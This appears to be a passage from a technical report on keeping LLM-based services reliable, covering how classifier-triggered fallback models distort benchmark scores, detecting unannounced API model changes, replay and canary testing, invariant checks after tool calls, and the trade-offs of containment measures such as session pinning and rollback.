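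A new code may mean only that different hardware handled the request, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers. The code changes too often for an engineer to investigate every change. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that later users can't tell whether a published test result still applies to the system behind the same name. They suggest that providers run models on secure hardware that signs each reply together with the exact configuration. This would let users tell, but it is expensive and works only if the provider cooperates.

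### Which model earned the benchmark score

A benchmark score has the same problem when a fallback model answers some of the questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, a program for running benchmarks. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records the model that produced each answer. If a fallback model answered, a second field records the model the evaluator asked for, the model that served the request, and the number of requests that fell back.

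Inspect records turns pinned to the fallback model in the same way. It then counts the fallbacks in each test task, so evaluators can filter out tasks that involved a second model. The record omits the policy area that triggered the switch, because Anthropic's API leaves it out once a fallback model has answered.

Without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can set Inspect to report refusals as errors instead.

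How evaluators treat fallbacks can greatly change a model's score. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Anthropic's models under two different treatments. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures for Fable 5, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives those for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Test | Score with fallback answers counted | Score with fallbacks counted as failures |
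|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5 | Vals Index (Vals AI's overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Neither column measures what Fable can do alone. On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two published scores correspond to 60 solved tasks, 28 by Fable alone and 32 with help. Fable therefore solved 42 percent of the 67 tasks it worked on alone, which is far higher than either score. But those 67 tasks triggered no classifier and may have been easier, so 42 percent is not a fair score for the whole test either.

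Developers should look at the scores that count fallback answers if they use fallback, and at the other scores if they don't. Judging how capable or dangerous Fable is requires testing it without the classifiers.

Some evaluators publish only a combined score. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index of ten tests, with fallbacks in about 8 percent of tasks. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output tokens. The 8 percent is a share of tasks and the 4 percent is a share of tokens, so they don't show that fallbacks halved.

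An evaluator can also miss the switch from Fable to Opus. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in tests run through Claude Code, the program recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have attributed Opus's work to Fable.

### Splitting quality by model, route and server

To find a fault that affects only some of the traffic, the engineer grades a sample of replies and groups the results by model, route and server. If the true shares of correct answers in two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of replies she needs from each group is roughly

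n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

She needs about 60 replies per group to tell 90 percent from 70 percent, and about 680 per group to tell 90 percent from 85 percent. These sample sizes give her an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 95 percent confidence level.

A gap between groups shows where to investigate, but not what caused it. The large model may score lower than the small one because the router gives it harder complaints. To check, she has to send the same requests to both models.

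Splitting the data might have helped in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three overlapping changes. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort. Later that month it introduced a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Comparing sessions that had been idle with the rest would probably have exposed the bug much sooner, because it affected only sessions that had been idle.

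Customers can find some of these failures in their own records. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude's behaviour had shifted.

### Replaying old conversations

Before the shop adds a model to its pool, the engineer can run the replay test that Khraishi and colleagues suggest. The shop's version would have these steps:

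1. Choose conversations that cover refunds, late returns and warranties, including some in which a switch went badly.
2. Cut each one just before a reply that the new model might have to write.
3. Have the new model and the current one each write that reply several times.
4. Grade the replies without showing the grader which model wrote them.

The new model must not issue real refunds during the test, so the software returns the stored tool results instead of running the tools. If the model calls a tool that the old one never called, there is no stored result, and a person has to judge whether the call made sense.

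Each replay is reliable for only one reply, because the customer's next message responded to what the old model wrote and might have been different after another reply. The shop also needs permission to use customers' conversations this way.

### Sending the same queries every day

A fixed set of daily queries can detect a change that the provider hasn't announced. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a version that uses few tokens. They set the model's randomness to its minimum, so it normally begins its answer to a given prompt the same way every time. For a few prompts, however, two opening tokens are almost equally likely, and the model switches between them. Even a slight change to the model can make it start with the same one every time.

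The researchers find five of these prompts for each endpoint (one provider's service for one model). They send each prompt 50 times to establish what is normal, then three times a day. If two openings are equally likely, a prompt produces the same one all three times on a quarter of days. All five do so by chance on only about one day in 1,000, so several such days in a row are strong evidence of a change.

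Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The other seven may also be real, but without confirmation the rate of false alarms is unknown. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year, although these were cheap models. The method doesn't work on every endpoint, since a wider search of 131 found a suitable prompt for only 78 percent.

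An earlier method from the same group, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), can detect a single step of extra training from the probabilities a model gives its tokens, but only 23 percent of the endpoints the group could reach on OpenRouter return those probabilities. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same prompts for every endpoint and accumulates evidence over time, so an engineer can stop testing once there is enough.

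These methods show that something changed, but not whether the change matters to customers. The shop should also run about 50 of its own cases each day, such as late returns, for which it already knows the correct decision. If one of these methods raises an alarm but the decisions stay the same, the engineer can probably wait.

### Trying a new version on live traffic

Stored cases can't cover everything customers will ask. In a shadow test, the shop sends copies of live requests to the new version and compares its replies with those the customers received. Customers never see the new replies, but the shop pays for both sets of replies.

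If the results are good, the shop can release the new version to a small group first, which engineers call a canary release. Each customer should stay on one version throughout, so that the test doesn't cause mid-conversation switches. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and sends 5 percent of them to the new version, that version handles 50 a day. At that rate, it would take about two weeks to collect the 680 replies needed to detect a fall from 90 to 85 percent.

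Staged releases, internal tests and code reviews can all miss faults. Anthropic was using canary groups in August 2025, when three bugs got through. In 2026 it tested its instruction for shorter replies internally for several weeks and found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop. The bug in idle sessions passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated display change hid it from staff in most sessions.

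Anthropic has since promised gradual releases, waiting periods and broader evaluations for changes that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version that customers use. These are sensible responses, but the company has not published any measurements of how well they work.

### Checking invariants after each tool call

Enforcing a rule in code can block a bad action, while a separate check can reveal that the enforcement has failed. After every tool call, the shop's software could check that:

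- the customer's refunds add up to no more than 100 dollars
- each tool call contains one valid set of arguments and has its own number
- the history contains every message the customer has sent
- no parcel is going to an address she has ruled out

These checks would catch both silent failures in *FailureAtlas* on the turn they happen. Counting messages would expose the race, and checking arguments would expose the merged calls before they entered the history. The checks should use the payment and message systems' own records, because a check that reads the same damaged history as the model will find nothing wrong.

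These checks need few resources, but each one covers only a condition that somebody has thought to write down. None of them can be used to judge whether travelling is a good reason for a late return.

### What containment prevents and costs

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session pinning | Changes of model during a conversation | Keeps some customers on a faulty server or weak model | Researchers have measured the effects of switches; the case for pinning is mostly judgement |
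| Smaller pool | Unfamiliar combinations of models | Fewer backups and specialities | Partly measured |
| Visible switching | Mistakes about which model answered | More complaints, and clues for people probing the safeguards | Judgement, plus the reaction to Fable's hidden limit |
| Rollback | Continued harm after a bad release | Loses the new version's improvements | Records of incidents |
| Refusing instead of substituting | Unnoticed answers from a weaker model | Customers get no answer | Benchmark scores show part of the cost |
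| One model with adjustable effort | Handoffs between models | No backup in an outage; quality still varies | One well-documented incident |

Session pinning prevents helpful switches as well as harmful ones, and the average switch in the switch matrix slightly raised the score. The shop should therefore let a conversation leave its pinned model if that model is failing.

Reducing the pool has a clearer benefit because it leaves fewer switches to test. With n models, a conversation can switch in n(n − 1) ways, so nine models give 72 switches and three give six. Choosing models from one family may also help. On CoQA, the reading test, switches among three GPT-5 models changed the score by at most 1.3 points. On Multi-IF, however, the smallest of the three gained about 10 points when it took over from a larger one, so a shared family does not guarantee consistent results. Using one family also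 leaves the shop dependent on one provider.

Rollback is quick once the cause is known. In 2025 Anthropic took eight days to identify and reverse a setting that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. In 2026 it reversed an instruction for shorter replies after four days, but kept a lower reasoning effort for 34 days. It also rolled back one of the 2025 changes on Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault there. Rolling back without reproducing the fault is reasonable when the old version is known to work and the new one brings little benefit.

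The benchmark scores give some idea of how much is lost by refusing. With fallback, models solved 16 of the 23 affected tasks on Terminal-Bench but only 32 of 195 on SRE Bench. Refusing would have lost all these solutions, but it would also have prevented many wrong attempts. For the shop, the better choice depends on whether it can undo a mistake. A customer worried about acid fumes needs an answer, even from a weaker model, but a disputed refund can wait for staff.

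A single model with adjustable effort avoids lost reasoning and sudden changes of style, but somebody still has to decide how much effort each question gets. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium, its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users complained that the program felt less intelligent, yet most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Choosing the default is therefore much like routing. A business that wants to keep its service running during an outage also still needs a second model.
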